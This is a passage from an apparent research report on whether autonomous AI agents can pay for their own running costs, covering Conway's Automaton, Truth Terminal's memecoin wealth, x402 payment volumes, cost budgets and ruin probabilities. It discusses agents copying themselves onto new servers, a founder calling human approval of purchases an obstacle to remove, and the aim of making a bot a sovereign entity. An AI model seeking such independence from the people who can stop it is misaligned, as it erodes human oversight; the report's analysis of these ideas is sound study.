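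On Qu and colleagues' scale, an automaton that covered its costs would be at Level 2, because its host could still stop it. It can also set up offspring agents on new servers, which looks like Level 3, but Conway owns those servers too, so the company could stop the automaton and all its offspring.

### How many automatons ran, and did any cover their costs?

At launch, Wen's website claimed that the first automaton was already running and earning, according to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, which quotes the passage. In an interview two days later, Wen claimed that thousands of automatons were constantly checking GitHub, which hosts the code, for new versions, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). Wen also wrote soon after the launch that more than 18,000 agents had registered, according to *华人00后做“本地Muse”，被硅谷AI圈疯抢，a16z和Anthropic都投了*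 (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many kept running, because one person can start many automatons, and an agent that runs out of credit an hour after registering still counts towards the total. The independent figures count GitHub stars, which are bookmarks. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* recorded 4,524 stars about three months after the repository opened, and 凤凰网 reported 7,300 in October. These figures show that many developers were interested, but they don't measure how many agents those developers ran.

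Payment records are another rough check on Wen's figure of 18,000 automatons. BeInCrypto, citing the blockchain analysts Artemis, reports about 57,000 x402 payments a day in February 2026, across all sellers. If 18,000 automatons had each made three a day, they would have made nearly all of those payments. It is therefore unlikely that 18,000 automatons were buying much through x402 one request at a time. Wen's figure could still be right, because an agent with prepaid credit needs few payments, and Automaton came out only in the second half of the month.

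The first money came from people. Creators could fund their agents, and Wen paid some of the bills himself. According to TBPN Digest, he loaded 1,000 dollars of server credits at a time, the agents used them up within minutes, and he reached the limit on his personal credit cards trying to keep up. It is unclear from the summary whether the agents had paid Conway for this computing. If they had, Wen was only advancing money that Conway would recover from their payments; otherwise, he was subsidizing thousands of agents. Either way, the servers depended on a person's credit cards, which Automaton was supposed to make unnecessary.

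Wen named no automaton that covered its costs. He said that agents with a profitable method would keep it secret, as human traders do, and he expected most agents to fail and a few to do very well. An agent could reasonably keep its trading method secret and still publish its wallet address, but none of the published accounts includes one.

A reader with the agent's wallet address could see its payments and deposits on the blockchain, but not any free credit from Conway, which would appear only in the company's own accounts. Convincing evidence that the agent funds itself would need to include Conway's billing records for the agent as well as its transactions.

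Three days after the launch, Christopher wrote that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale. By October, Conway Research was promoting a different product. Infobae's *Un joven programador lanzó un asistente de IA que no guarda ningún* (2026) reports that the company had raised $13.5 million and was testing Underdog, a personal assistant that runs on the user's computer. 凤凰网 describes Automaton as the project that made Wen well known and doesn't mention any automatons that were still running.

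Underdog reverses two of Automaton's main ideas. Its user supplies the computer, so the agent doesn't pay for hosting. When the agent buys something, it gets a single-use card for the exact amount from the payment company Stripe, then waits for the user to approve the purchase. In February, Wen had called that kind of approval the obstacle to remove.

In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes hiring an agent called Pip in September. Pip had been emailing strangers to ask for freelance work that would pay for its use of a model.

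### How much do agents buy through x402?

Large companies have supported x402 more readily than agents have used it. API Evangelist reports that the x402 Foundation, which maintains the protocol, began operating on 14 July 2026 with about forty member organisations. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare supports x402 payments for tools and content, but Christopher notes that buying the computing itself without an account is a different problem. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, is a competing standard.

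Estimates of how much money passes through x402 vary enormously. The table gives the main ones in US dollars.

| Estimate | Period | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered total | To December 2025 | Over $335 million | CryptoRank |
| Coinbase's total | To April 2026 | About $50 million | Spark |
| Total without identified fake and test payments | To 21 April 2026 | $19 million | The Defiant |
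| The x402 website's count | 30 days, early 2026 | $24 million | CryptoRank |
| Allium's count | 30 days, early 2026 | About $3 million | CryptoRank |
| Artemis's count | 30 days, early 2026 | Under $2 million | CryptoRank |

Much of the disagreement is about wash trading, in which one person controls both the buyer and the seller and sends money back and forth to make a service look busy. This costs little because only the fees are lost. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* reports that Artemis classed about 48 per cent of x402 payments, and 81 per cent of the money, as manipulated. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that the share of manipulated payments averaged 64 per cent over the 91 days ending on 7 February 2026, and reached 90 per cent on one day.

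MEXC's *a16z and Artemis question hype around AI agent payments and x402 transaction* (2026) reports that the dispute became public in March, when Noah Levine, a partner at the crypto investment firm a16z crypto, challenged figures from the x402 website that Bloomberg had just published. His objection carries some weight because his firm had little to gain from making the market look smaller.

Artemis doesn't publish its filter's rules, because cheats could then avoid them, so nobody else can check the results. It also keeps revising the rules. At face value, the December figures leave about 64 million dollars of genuine trade, but the total that Artemis and the card company Visa accepted the following April was 19 million. A cumulative total can't fall, so the two estimates must use different rules or count different payments. The April figure is better, because Visa's *Agentic Payments*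 explains what the figure leaves out and gives a date for the data. The figure may still be too high, because it excludes only the fake payments that Artemis identified.

The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that roughly 4,000 wallets made about 90 per cent of this spending, an average total of some 4,300 dollars each. Coinbase counted 69,000 active agents. If each had one wallet, the other 65,000 spent an average of about 29 dollars in the protocol's first year.

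Individual payments are small, with a recent average of about 11 cents on x402 and 9 cents on the Machine Payments Protocol, according to Crypto News Navigator. x402 is meant for small payments, but an agent charging typical prices needs many sales to cover its costs. The example agent from the start of this report, which spends 8 dollars a day, would have to make 73 sales a day at 11 cents each to break even.

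The volume of x402 payments is also weak evidence about self-funding agents, because most of these wallets serve a human owner. *AI agents are starting to buy things* gives the example of StableEnrich, which sells business contact data for a few cents per request. Its customers are sales teams whose software pays automatically with their employers' money. x402 doesn't record where a wallet's money came from, so the totals don't separate agents that earn their own money from agents that are given it.

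### Sellers that refuse agents

Even an agent that can pay needs a seller willing to serve it. Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026, and Newcomer's *Agents Promise to Remake the Web* reports that Amazon announced it would block Muse from shopping on its site. Shopify, which runs online shops for other companies, agreed to let Muse check out across its platform. Muse had a large company behind it and a human customer to pay the bill, but a self-funding agent has nobody to negotiate such a deal for it.

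Many websites also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs. Newcomer reports that users of Instinct, another assistant, complain that it keeps asking them to solve these puzzles. A self-funding agent has no user to ask, so it would have to find another seller or pay someone to solve the puzzle.

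## How much must an agent earn to keep running?

A small agent that posts on social media can run for about $70 a month at late-2026 prices, while an agent that repairs software around the clock can spend more than $4,500. Qu and colleagues left such figures out of their scale of independence, but they did state the condition that an agent must meet to fund itself. Over a chosen period, such as a month, Qu and colleagues require that

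$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{model}} + C_{\text{tools}} + C_{\text{server}} + C_{\text{fees}} + C_{\text{waste}}$$

The left side is the agent's expected revenue, which is the average of its possible revenues weighted by probability. The costs on the right are model calls (inference), outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries.

### Two monthly budgets

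Model companies charge by the token, which here means a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word, not a cryptocurrency token. Suppose an agent publishes 140 posts a day, as the original Spore.fun agent did, and each post takes 10,000 tokens of input (instructions, memories and the conversation so far) and 500 tokens of output. The agent uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model for which Phala's *Pricing* listed $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens in November 2026. It runs on the smallest enclave server in Phala's *Instance Types*, which costs 5.8 cents an hour plus a little for the disk.

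A second agent repairs 200 software faults a day with Kimi K3, a much stronger model, and rents a server with four times the memory. It uses the model's highest effort setting, where effort controls how much the model reasons before it acts. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five real repair tasks. The geometric mean cost of a run was about 12 cents at the lowest effort setting and 56 cents at the highest, and the ordinary averages are somewhat higher.

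The remaining entries are assumptions. Both agents buy web lookups at Firecrawl's price of one cent each. The first agent buys 20 a day, and the second buys five per repair. Each payment costs a tenth of a cent in fees, which is consistent with the fractions of a cent that Xu gives. Each agent repeats a fifth of its model work.

| Monthly cost | Posting agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $15 | $3,366 |
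| Tools | $6 | $300 |
| Server and disk | $44 | $177 |
| Transaction fees | $1 | $30 |
| Retries | $3 | $673 |
| **Total** | **$69** | **$4,546** |

The posting agent would need 21 sales a day at 11 cents each, the recent average for an x402 payment. The coding agent would need to earn 76 cents per repair if customers paid for all 6,000 repairs a month.

The imagined coding agent's bill comes to about $150 a day. The AI company Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, costs businesses an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and less than $30 for 90% of users. But the imagined agent runs continuously, while Claude Code is idle for much of the day between its developer's instructions.

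Neither agent runs its own model. At Phala, an enclave with a graphics processor powerful enough to run one starts at $4.40 an hour, or $3,168 a month, which is 46 times the posting agent's whole budget. The cheapest one cost $3.50 an hour six months earlier, so hosting prices can also rise. Small servers can be cheaper at other providers. SCRT Labs' *Simple, Transparent Pricing* lists a server the same size as the posting agent's for 3 cents an hour, which would cut that agent's total to about $46 a month.

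### What moves the threshold

The coding agent could save most by reasoning less. Running Kimi K3 at its lowest effort setting would cut the agent's monthly total from $4,546 to about $1,350. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings on eight models. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The paper recommends starting low and raising the effort only after a failed check. In its tests, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. An agent selling repairs could do the same if it had a reliable test of its own work, but without one it may not learn of a failure until the customer refuses to pay.

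Spending less on each call can also raise the total cost. When Sun and colleagues turned off reasoning in GPT-5.6-luna, it needed an average of 21.5 calls for tasks that had taken 5.4 at low reasoning effort, and the bill was more than four times as high. An agent that switches to a smaller model when its credit runs low, as Automaton does, runs the same risk, because the smaller model may cost less per token but more per finished job.

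Token prices have been falling, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the price of AI is falling thirteenfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted list prices across the market for the models' capability and found that they fell only about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last six months of that period. Zhu couldn't establish that the price of a completed task fell, but the data covered too few of the models behind Epoch AI's estimate to test that estimate.

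The coding agent would need about $820 a month if its bill for model calls and retries fell thirteenfold, and about $2,930 if the bill fell by 40 per cent. With the same reductions, the posting agent would need $52 or $61 a month. Its two figures are close because most of its money goes on the server.

An agent gets the larger saving only if it keeps switching to newer models and doesn't need more capability. Its competitors can switch too, so the price it can charge for the same work will probably also fall. Current model prices may not last. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that model companies with spare capacity have been selling below cost to win customers.

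Cheaper tokens don't necessarily lead to smaller bills, either. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day in July 2025, less than half the later figure. The cost may have risen because developers are using stronger models or giving it longer jobs.

Long jobs are expensive mainly because they fail more often. *Agent economics*, a forum post that builds on work by the philosopher Toby Ord, assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a job. If it completes a one-hour job half the time, it completes a two-hour job about 25 per cent of the time and a four-hour job about 6 per cent. It would need 16 attempts on average to complete the four-hour job, or 64 hours of work for four hours' pay, compared with two hours of work for one hour's pay on the one-hour job.

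As agents improve, this problem shifts to longer jobs. An agent that completes half of all sixteen-hour jobs would complete 84 per cent of four-hour ones on the same assumption. Redwood Research also finds that the longer the task, the more likely a successful run is to cost less than a set fraction of a human's pay. This is compatible with the forum post's arithmetic, because Redwood Research makes that comparison only for successful runs, and an agent also has to pay for failed ones.

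An agent can spend more on tasks it fails than on tasks it completes. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 coding problems, four times each. The models generally used more tokens on problems they all failed than on problems they all solved, probably because they could not recognize when to stop. They also underestimated their token use, so an agent that set prices from its own forecasts would tend to charge too little.

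Smékal offers a cheaper way to forecast, in which one 11-cent trial run at low effort predicted the cost of the same task under other settings with a typical error of 36 per cent. An agent would have to budget 1.9 times the prediction to cover the true cost in nine cases out of ten. The trial would add about a seventh to the coding agent's 76 cents.

An agent with little work can save money by stopping its server when idle. Phala charges only for the disk while a server is stopped, according to its *Pricing* guide for developers. If the posting agent ran for four hours a day, its hosting would cost about $9 a month instead of $44. But a stopped server can't restart itself or respond to customers, so the agent would need another program to start it, which would also need hosting.

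Each time an agent wakes, it pays to reread its history or a summary of it. Model companies charge much less for text they have processed recently, but Anthropic's discount expires after five minutes for customers who pay by the token. On Kimi K3 at Phala's prices, rereading a 100,000-token history costs 3 cents with the discount and 30 cents without it. An agent that woke every hour and reread everything at full price would spend $216 a month before doing any work. If it reread a 5,000-token summary instead, it would spend about $11 a month.

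### How long savings last

For an agent that spends more than it earns, the runway is

$$\text{runway} = \frac{\text{treasury}}{\text{monthly spending} - \text{monthly income}}$$

The original Spore.fun agent's tokens were worth $114,072 on paper in May 2025. An agent with that much cash and no income could run for about 19 years at $500 a month. At $5,000 a month, a little more than the coding agent's budget, it could run for about 23 months.

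The runway formula assumes that income and spending stay constant. If an agent on average earns at least as much as it spends, the formula gives no date when the money runs out, but the agent can still go bankrupt after a series of bad months.

### Why breaking even is not enough

This illustration uses invented figures. Suppose an agent's net income averages $m$ dollars a month, with a standard deviation of $s$, and that monthly incomes are independent and follow a bell curve. Suppose also that the agent never pays out its profits and stops for good if its reserve ever reaches zero.

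To lose $10,000, the agent must first lose $5,000 and then lose another $5,000. If the chance of ever losing $5,000 is $p$, the chance of ever losing $10,000 is $p^2$. The probability of ruin therefore shrinks exponentially as the starting reserve $B$ grows, with the form $e^{-kB}$ for some number $k$.

The risk today must also equal the average of the risks that the agent might face a month from now. If $X$ is next month's net income, this requires the average of $e^{-kX}$ to be 1. For a bell curve that average is $e^{-km + k^2s^2/2}$, which equals 1 when $k = 2m/s^2$. The result is

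$$P(\text{ruin}) = e^{-2mB/s^2}$$

Strictly, this holds for a balance that changes continuously, and it is a good approximation when monthly changes are small compared with the reserve.

Suppose an agent has a reserve of $5,000 and makes an average profit of $100 a month, with a standard deviation of $1,000. The exponent is −1, so the agent has a 37 per cent chance of eventually going bankrupt even though it is profitable on average. Doubling the reserve reduces the risk to 14 per cent. Getting it below 5 per cent takes a reserve of about $15,000, which is more than twelve years of average profit.

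If the average profit is zero, the formula gives a probability of 1, so the agent is certain to run out of money eventually. Half of all agents that start with $5,000 and have the same monthly variation would do so within about four and a half years. Yet an agent with zero average profit meets Qu and colleagues' break-even condition, which requires only that expected revenue at least equal cost. They also recommend keeping reserves to absorb variance and failures, but with zero average profit, a larger reserve only delays ruin.

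Most of the variation probably comes from revenue. Smékal found that identical runs typically differed in cost by about a third. If the costs of the coding agent's 6,000 repairs varied independently by that much, the differences would largely cancel out and its monthly bill would vary by only about $13. A standard deviation of $1,000 would more plausibly come from customers leaving or from a fault that spoils many jobs at once.

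Real agents would depart from the formula's assumptions. An agent is safer than the formula implies if it cuts its spending as its balance falls. It is less safe if its bad months come in clusters or its average profit declines over time.

### Profit in one field, or now and then

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that agents can't earn enough to support themselves. They accept that this is true in the near term, but argue that an agent only needs to be profitable in a narrow field or during some periods, and that more kinds of work will become profitable as costs fall.

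Average profit understates the risk of depending on one field. If the agent with the 37 per cent risk earned half its income in each of two fields that varied independently, its average profit would still be $100 a month, but the variance would halve and the risk would fall to 14 per cent. A field can also close, for instance because a platform bans agents, and this is much more dangerous for an agent that costs more to run. With $5,000 in reserve and no income, the coding agent could keep spending at its usual rate for 33 days while it looked for other work, and the posting agent could do so for about six years.

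Suppose an agent profits only occasionally, losing $500 in four months out of five and making $2,500 in the fifth, with the good months arriving at random. It also averages $100 a month. If it starts with $5,000, its exact chance of ruin is 47 per cent. The formula gives 50 per cent, which is close even though these months don't follow a bell curve. If the agent could go dormant in the bad months and lose only $100 in each, its chance of ruin would fall below one in 10,000. Occasional profit can therefore be enough for an agent that can cut most of its costs and still detect when work returns.

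Qu and colleagues' conclusion doesn't require every agent to survive, either. If 100 agents each faced a 37 per cent risk of failing, about 63 would be expected to last. Keeping the average profit above zero is the harder condition to meet. Qu and colleagues expect that agents able to copy themselves cheaply would push down the pay for standardised digital work. A profitable field would attract more of them until little profit was left, and an agent whose average profit has fallen to zero will eventually run out of money, however large its reserve.

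## Can an agent live on its own token?

A token can give an agent a large reserve before it has any customers, but the agent needs buyers to turn that reserve into money. It can sell tokens it kept at launch, collect a fee on other people's trades, or sell tokens it receives as gifts. The money always comes from people who buy or trade the token. A memecoin gives them no share of any income, so they will keep paying only while they enjoy taking part or expect to resell at a higher price.

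### Selling tokens

Suppose an agent issues 1 billion tokens and keeps 100 million. A liquidity pool holds another 100 million along with $50,000 in stablecoins, and other people hold the remaining 800 million. The price is $50,000 divided by 100 million, or $0.0005 per token, so the agent's holding is worth $50,000 on paper.

Under the constant-product formula, selling everything doubles the pool's tokens to 200 million and halves its dollars. The agent receives $25,000 before fees, and the price falls by 75 per cent, to an eightieth of a cent. In general, an agent that sells $n$ tokens into a pool of $T$ tokens and $D$ dollars receives

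$$D \times \frac{n}{T+n}$$

This is always less than $D$, however many tokens the agent owns. Selling in small portions doesn't raise the total unless new buyers put dollars into the pool between sales.

The posting agent from the previous section costs $69 a month, so it could run for thirty years on $25,000, while the coding agent could run for five and a half months. But other holders can sell too, and their sales draw on the same $50,000. The table shows what the agent would get for its 100 million tokens if other holders sold some of theirs first.

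| Tokens that others sell first | Dollars left in the pool | The agent's proceeds | Posting agent's runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $25,000 | 30 years |
| 100 million | $25,000 | $8,333 | 10 years |
| 400 million | $10,000 | $1,667 | 2 years |
| 800 million | $5,556 | $556 | 8 months |

### How Truth Terminal got its money

Truth Terminal, the chatbot that became rich from a memecoin in October 2024, relied on gifts. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, had set two copies of Anthropic's Claude model talking to each other endlessly. In one of about 9,000 conversations, they invented a religion based on goatse, an obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey then trained Truth Terminal on his own exchanges with Claude. According to Blake Dodge, who interviewed him for Pirate Wires' *Slop World*, a coding error filled the training data with Claude's refusals, and the new model wrote crude,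 attention-seeking jokes. Ayrey gave it an account on X in July 2024.

The investor Marc Andreessen was one of the bot's first followers and negotiated with it in public. According to Squiffs in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, the bot asked for $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust the model and $20,000 to $30,000 as security in case it could no longer make money. Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin as a one-time grant.

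MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* adds that the bot first gave him a Bitcoin address it had made up, so Ayrey had to create a real wallet. The same article claims the bot has earned 66 million dollars and can't spend any of it, which a sale in 2025 contradicts, so its other details may be unreliable too. But Ayrey very probably did create the wallet because, as the blog amistrongeryet points out, a program that only posted on X had no way to open one.

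On 10 October 2024, someone launched a memecoin on Pump.fun called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a name taken from the bot's posts. The tokens were worth about $4,000 in total at launch. Squiffs reports that traders who had bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it, and the bot then officially endorsed it. Six days after the launch, the total value passed $300 million, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024).

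Accounts differ on whether Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself. Hu and Rong say it did, while Marino and Juels (2025) say in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that it received a wallet containing the token. The people closest to the events say someone else created GOAT. Ayrey told the Collective Intelligence Project that people "felt the urge to produce meme coins" around the model's ideas. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) attribute GOAT to an anonymous developer in *Truth Terminal*.

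Truth Terminal promoted GOAT but didn't create it, and the history of its wallet supports this. Arkham reports that an X user prompted the bot to post a Solana address, and that other users then sent GOAT to it. An issuer wouldn't have needed strangers to send it tokens. Confusion about who created GOAT may come from the bot's earlier talks with Andreessen, in which it proposed its own token, to be sold only to people who had interacted with it enough.

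By mid-October the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000 on paper. That was only 0.2 per cent of the supply, whereas Spore.fun's agents kept 10 per cent of their own tokens. Other people sent the bot their own memecoins, hoping it would mention the coins. This was cheap advertising, because someone who gives away 1 per cent of a new token and keeps the rest comes out ahead on paper if the publicity raises the price by slightly more than 1 per cent.

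Such donors have a reason to keep giving only while the bot's posts move prices. *Slop World* reports that scammers and fans made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour and posted at it nonstop. The bot once promoted a token after an account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", and eventually added a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with crypto accounts. The filter protected the jokes that had made the bot popular, but it also gave donors less reason to send tokens.

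### Who controls Truth Terminal's wallets?

In October 2024, Ayrey posted that he managed the bot's wallet himself and would transfer it to a trust or something similar, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He also said that he personally held 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him, and that he hadn't traded since the excitement began because he knew too much about how the bot worked.

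He set up a foundation in January 2025. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that the foundation manages the bot's wallets and intellectual property, and has enough money to hire staff, award grants and buy processors. According to *Slop World*, the foundation lets the bot enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. CoinGape describes a council of people who act as its agents and advocates.

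Coinlive quotes Ayrey calling the foundation a short-term "guardianship", with the ultimate goal of making Truth Terminal a sovereign entity. On Orb, a site for viewing blockchain records, the page *TruthTerminal Truth Collective Multisig Transaction History* identifies one of the wallets as a multisig, which needs approval from more than one key. That would suit a group of custodians, though the page doesn't show who they are.

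The foundation soon had to sell tokens without collapsing their price. The bot had received a large amount of Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by its posts, which reached a total market value of $2.4 billion that January. On 21 January, an anonymous buyer privately bought some of the bot's Fartcoin and agreed not to resell it in a way that would affect the market. CryptoRank reports that 15 million Fartcoin left the wallet in the deal, and that the bot's new address still held more than $7.4 million worth.

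A private sale avoids the price drop that selling into a pool would cause. The buyer takes on that risk and will usually want a discount. ChainCatcher doesn't give the price, but even a heavily discounted sale of this size would probably have paid to run a small posting agent for many years.

Truth Terminal's income was therefore probably more than enough, but people controlled the money. First Ayrey and then the foundation decided what to sell. Ayrey also influenced the posts that attracted the gifts. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* notes that he approved them before publication, and he told the Collective Intelligence Project that he selected among the model's possible continuations. He has also said, however, that the bot wrote all its posts itself.

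### How long do agent tokens keep their value?

GOAT peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*. At that price, the whole supply was worth about $1.36 billion. By April 2026 the price had fallen to 1.9 cents. In August 2026, CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* put the total value at about $14 million, 99 per cent below the peak. The 1.93 million GOAT in the bot's wallet in mid-October 2024 would have been worth $2.6 million at the peak and about $27,000 in August 2026.

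SPORE lost 99.9 per cent of its value in less than two years. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* reports that a token named after Clawdbot, the program now called OpenClaw, lost 96 per cent of its value in 24 hours in January 2026. An agent with $50,000 in that token would have had $2,000 left a day later. Steinberger, who created Clawdbot, had nothing to do with the token and called any project that claimed his involvement a scam.

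These three tokens were well known enough to get press coverage, so they don't show how an ordinary agent token performs. The typical one has probably done worse, because many tokens never attract enough buyers to have a meaningful peak. Calculating a proper survival rate would require counting how many of the agent tokens launched in a given month could still pay for a server a year later.

Between their peaks and their latest prices, GOAT halved about every three months on average, and SPORE a little faster. A decline like this makes a large treasury much less useful than it looks. Suppose an agent pays bills of $c$ dollars a month by selling tokens. Its tokens are worth $V$ dollars at the start, and their price halves every $h$ months. The number of tokens it must sell to pay the same bill then doubles every $h$ months. Adding up these sales until the tokens run out gives

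$$\text{runway} = \frac{h}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{V \ln 2}{h\,c}\right)$$

If the price halves every three months, the posting agent could run for 15 months on tokens worth $10,000 at the start. With $100,000 worth, it could run for 25 months, only ten months longer. In stablecoins, $10,000 would last twelve years. For the coding agent, $100,000 would last about 8 months in tokens and 22 months in stablecoins. The formula also assumes that the agent can always sell at the quoted price, so the real runways on tokens would be shorter.

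To last, an agent should therefore sell early and keep the proceeds in stablecoins. But other holders can see its wallet, and a large sale may persuade them to sell too. Truth Terminal's foundation was careful about the market price when it sold Fartcoin, but according to ChainCatcher, it used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT for the long term. Coinlive put GOAT's price at about 36 cents around the time Ayrey announced the foundation. GOAT bought at that price and held until August 2026 would have lost 96 per cent of its value.

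### Living on trading fees

Liquidity pools charge a fee on each trade, which usually goes to the people who supplied the reserves. A launch service can instead send part of the fee to the agent, which can then pay for its model without selling its own tokens. Traders pay the fee whether the price is rising or falling.

If the fee is 1 per cent and the agent gets half, the posting agent needs $13,800 of trading a month to cover its monthly costs of $69. The coding agent needs about $909,000. Traders pay the whole fee, once when they buy a token and again when they sell it. They have little reason to accept this once the price stops moving and nobody is talking about the token.

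An agent could keep earning trading fees after its token holdings have lost most of their value. Even after its 99 per cent fall, GOAT had $1.29 million of trading in one day in August 2026, according to CoinGecko. A fee of half a per cent on that would be about $6,400, more than the coding agent spends in a month. This is an upper limit, because much of the trading takes place on exchanges such as OKX and Bybit, which set their own fees, and some of the reported volume may be wash trading. At SPORE's trading volume of seven cents a day, an agent with the same percentage fee would earn about one cent a month.

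Someone also has to direct the fees to the agent. A stranger who launches a token about an agent can keep the fees, and the agent's maker can refuse them, as Steinberger did. Truth Terminal had no automatic claim on fees from GOAT because it hadn't launched the token.

Agent platforms also have their own tokens, but the prices reflect what traders will pay and are a poor guide to what the agents earn. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) puts the total value of the token of Virtuals, a platform for launching agents and making money from them, at $500 million to $800 million. The token of Olas, a similar project, was worth about $10 million. To find out whether trading fees keep an agent running, an outsider would need its fee receipts and model bills for the same months.

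Tokens can also hide how much an agent's computing costs. Wu reports that Chutes, a leading part of the Bittensor computing network, gives suppliers tokens worth $20 to $40 for every dollar it earns from customers. The suppliers depend on other people buying those tokens. An agent that rents computing from such a network may get a low price only because these buyers are paying most of the cost.

Wu compares this to the early years of Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which also lost money to attract customers. Those companies could cover the losses with income from their other businesses, while a network that pays in tokens needs the token to keep its value. Bittensor halved its daily issue of new tokens in December 2025, so its suppliers will need more money from customers unless the token's price rises enough to make up the difference.

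### The case for starting with a token

The best argument for a token is that it can raise money before the agent has anything to sell. Truth Terminal's wallet reached about $656,000 on paper within a week of GOAT's launch. An agent that sells services has to find customers one at a time and pay for its model while it looks.

Token holders also have a financial reason to promote the agent. Truth Terminal had 8,000 followers after its first week on X, 113,000 soon after GOAT's launch, and about 250,000 by March 2025. It is hard to tell how much of this growth came from the token, because the bot was popular before GOAT existed and Andreessen's grant had brought it publicity.

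The main objection is that an agent with only a token depends on a single source of income, which may not last. Qu and colleagues note that profit opportunities decay over time. Token sales, trading fees and gifts all depend on public interest in the agent and its token. When people lose interest, the price falls, trading slows and the gifts stop, usually at about the same time. Adding fees and gifts to token sales would therefore reduce the risk of ruin much less than adding an independent source of income.

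The objection is weaker if the agent uses its token only to get started. In the pool example, an agent that sold all its tokens before the other holders would have $25,000 in stablecoins and would no longer depend on the token's price. While the agent looked for paying customers, that money would last the posting agent thirty years but the coding agent less than six months.

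## Can an agent live on money earned from customers or trading?

Agents have become much better at paid work since 2025, but tests of their earnings usually leave out some of the cost of running the agents. A shop, for example, can make a profit on every drink it sells and still lose money after paying for the model that sets its prices. In the best-known test of freelance work, the strongest agent completes about one project in six to a standard that a client would accept. Real small businesses run by agents have mostly lost money.

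### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on work that people had already done for money. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and include 3D models, floor plans, advertising videos and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though the median cost was $200.

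The best agent at the index's release in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1 per cent, apparently from an earlier set of results.)

Qu and colleagues cite the index as showing agents completing freelance projects on Upwork, but no client hired or paid these agents. The testers paid for the models and machines. They limited how much each agent could spend on a project, and that limit can be roughly compared with what the agent might have earned. The third column below assumes that every accepted project paid the average price of $632.60.

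| Agent or model | Automation rate | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

On this estimate, Opus 4.8 would just cover its model bill even if it spent the full $50 on every project. Fable 5 would need to spend less than $100 on average to do the same. It may well have, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that most projects would finish below them. The strongest models may be close to paying for their own model calls if they were paid what humans charge for the same work.

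The estimate is generous, though. A few expensive projects raise the average price, and at the median price of $200, Fable 5 would earn only $32 per attempt. Each agent could also use a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications for up to 24 hours, and a graphics processor when it needed one. These would add to a real agent's costs. A real agent would also have to find clients, but Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* excludes projects that require direct contact with a client, so none of the agents had to win a job, ask about an unclear brief or persuade anyone to pay.

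An agent could improve its odds by taking only the jobs it does well. Scale Labs reports that the early successes were mostly in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. But agents are poor judges of finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human decisions about older models. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, whereas human evaluators passed 6.25 and 8.33 per cent. An agent that relied on this judge to forecast its income would expect two to three times as much as it received.

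The agents' automation rate stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer, measured by the time a professional had needed. This doesn't fit the assumption in the forum post discussed earlier that an agent's chance of success falls steadily with the length of a job, though that may hold for coding. A freelance agent would probably do better to choose jobs by type than by length.

Mazeika and colleagues do have a measure that includes the agents' costs, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if the buyer always chooses the cheapest acceptable version, human or AI:

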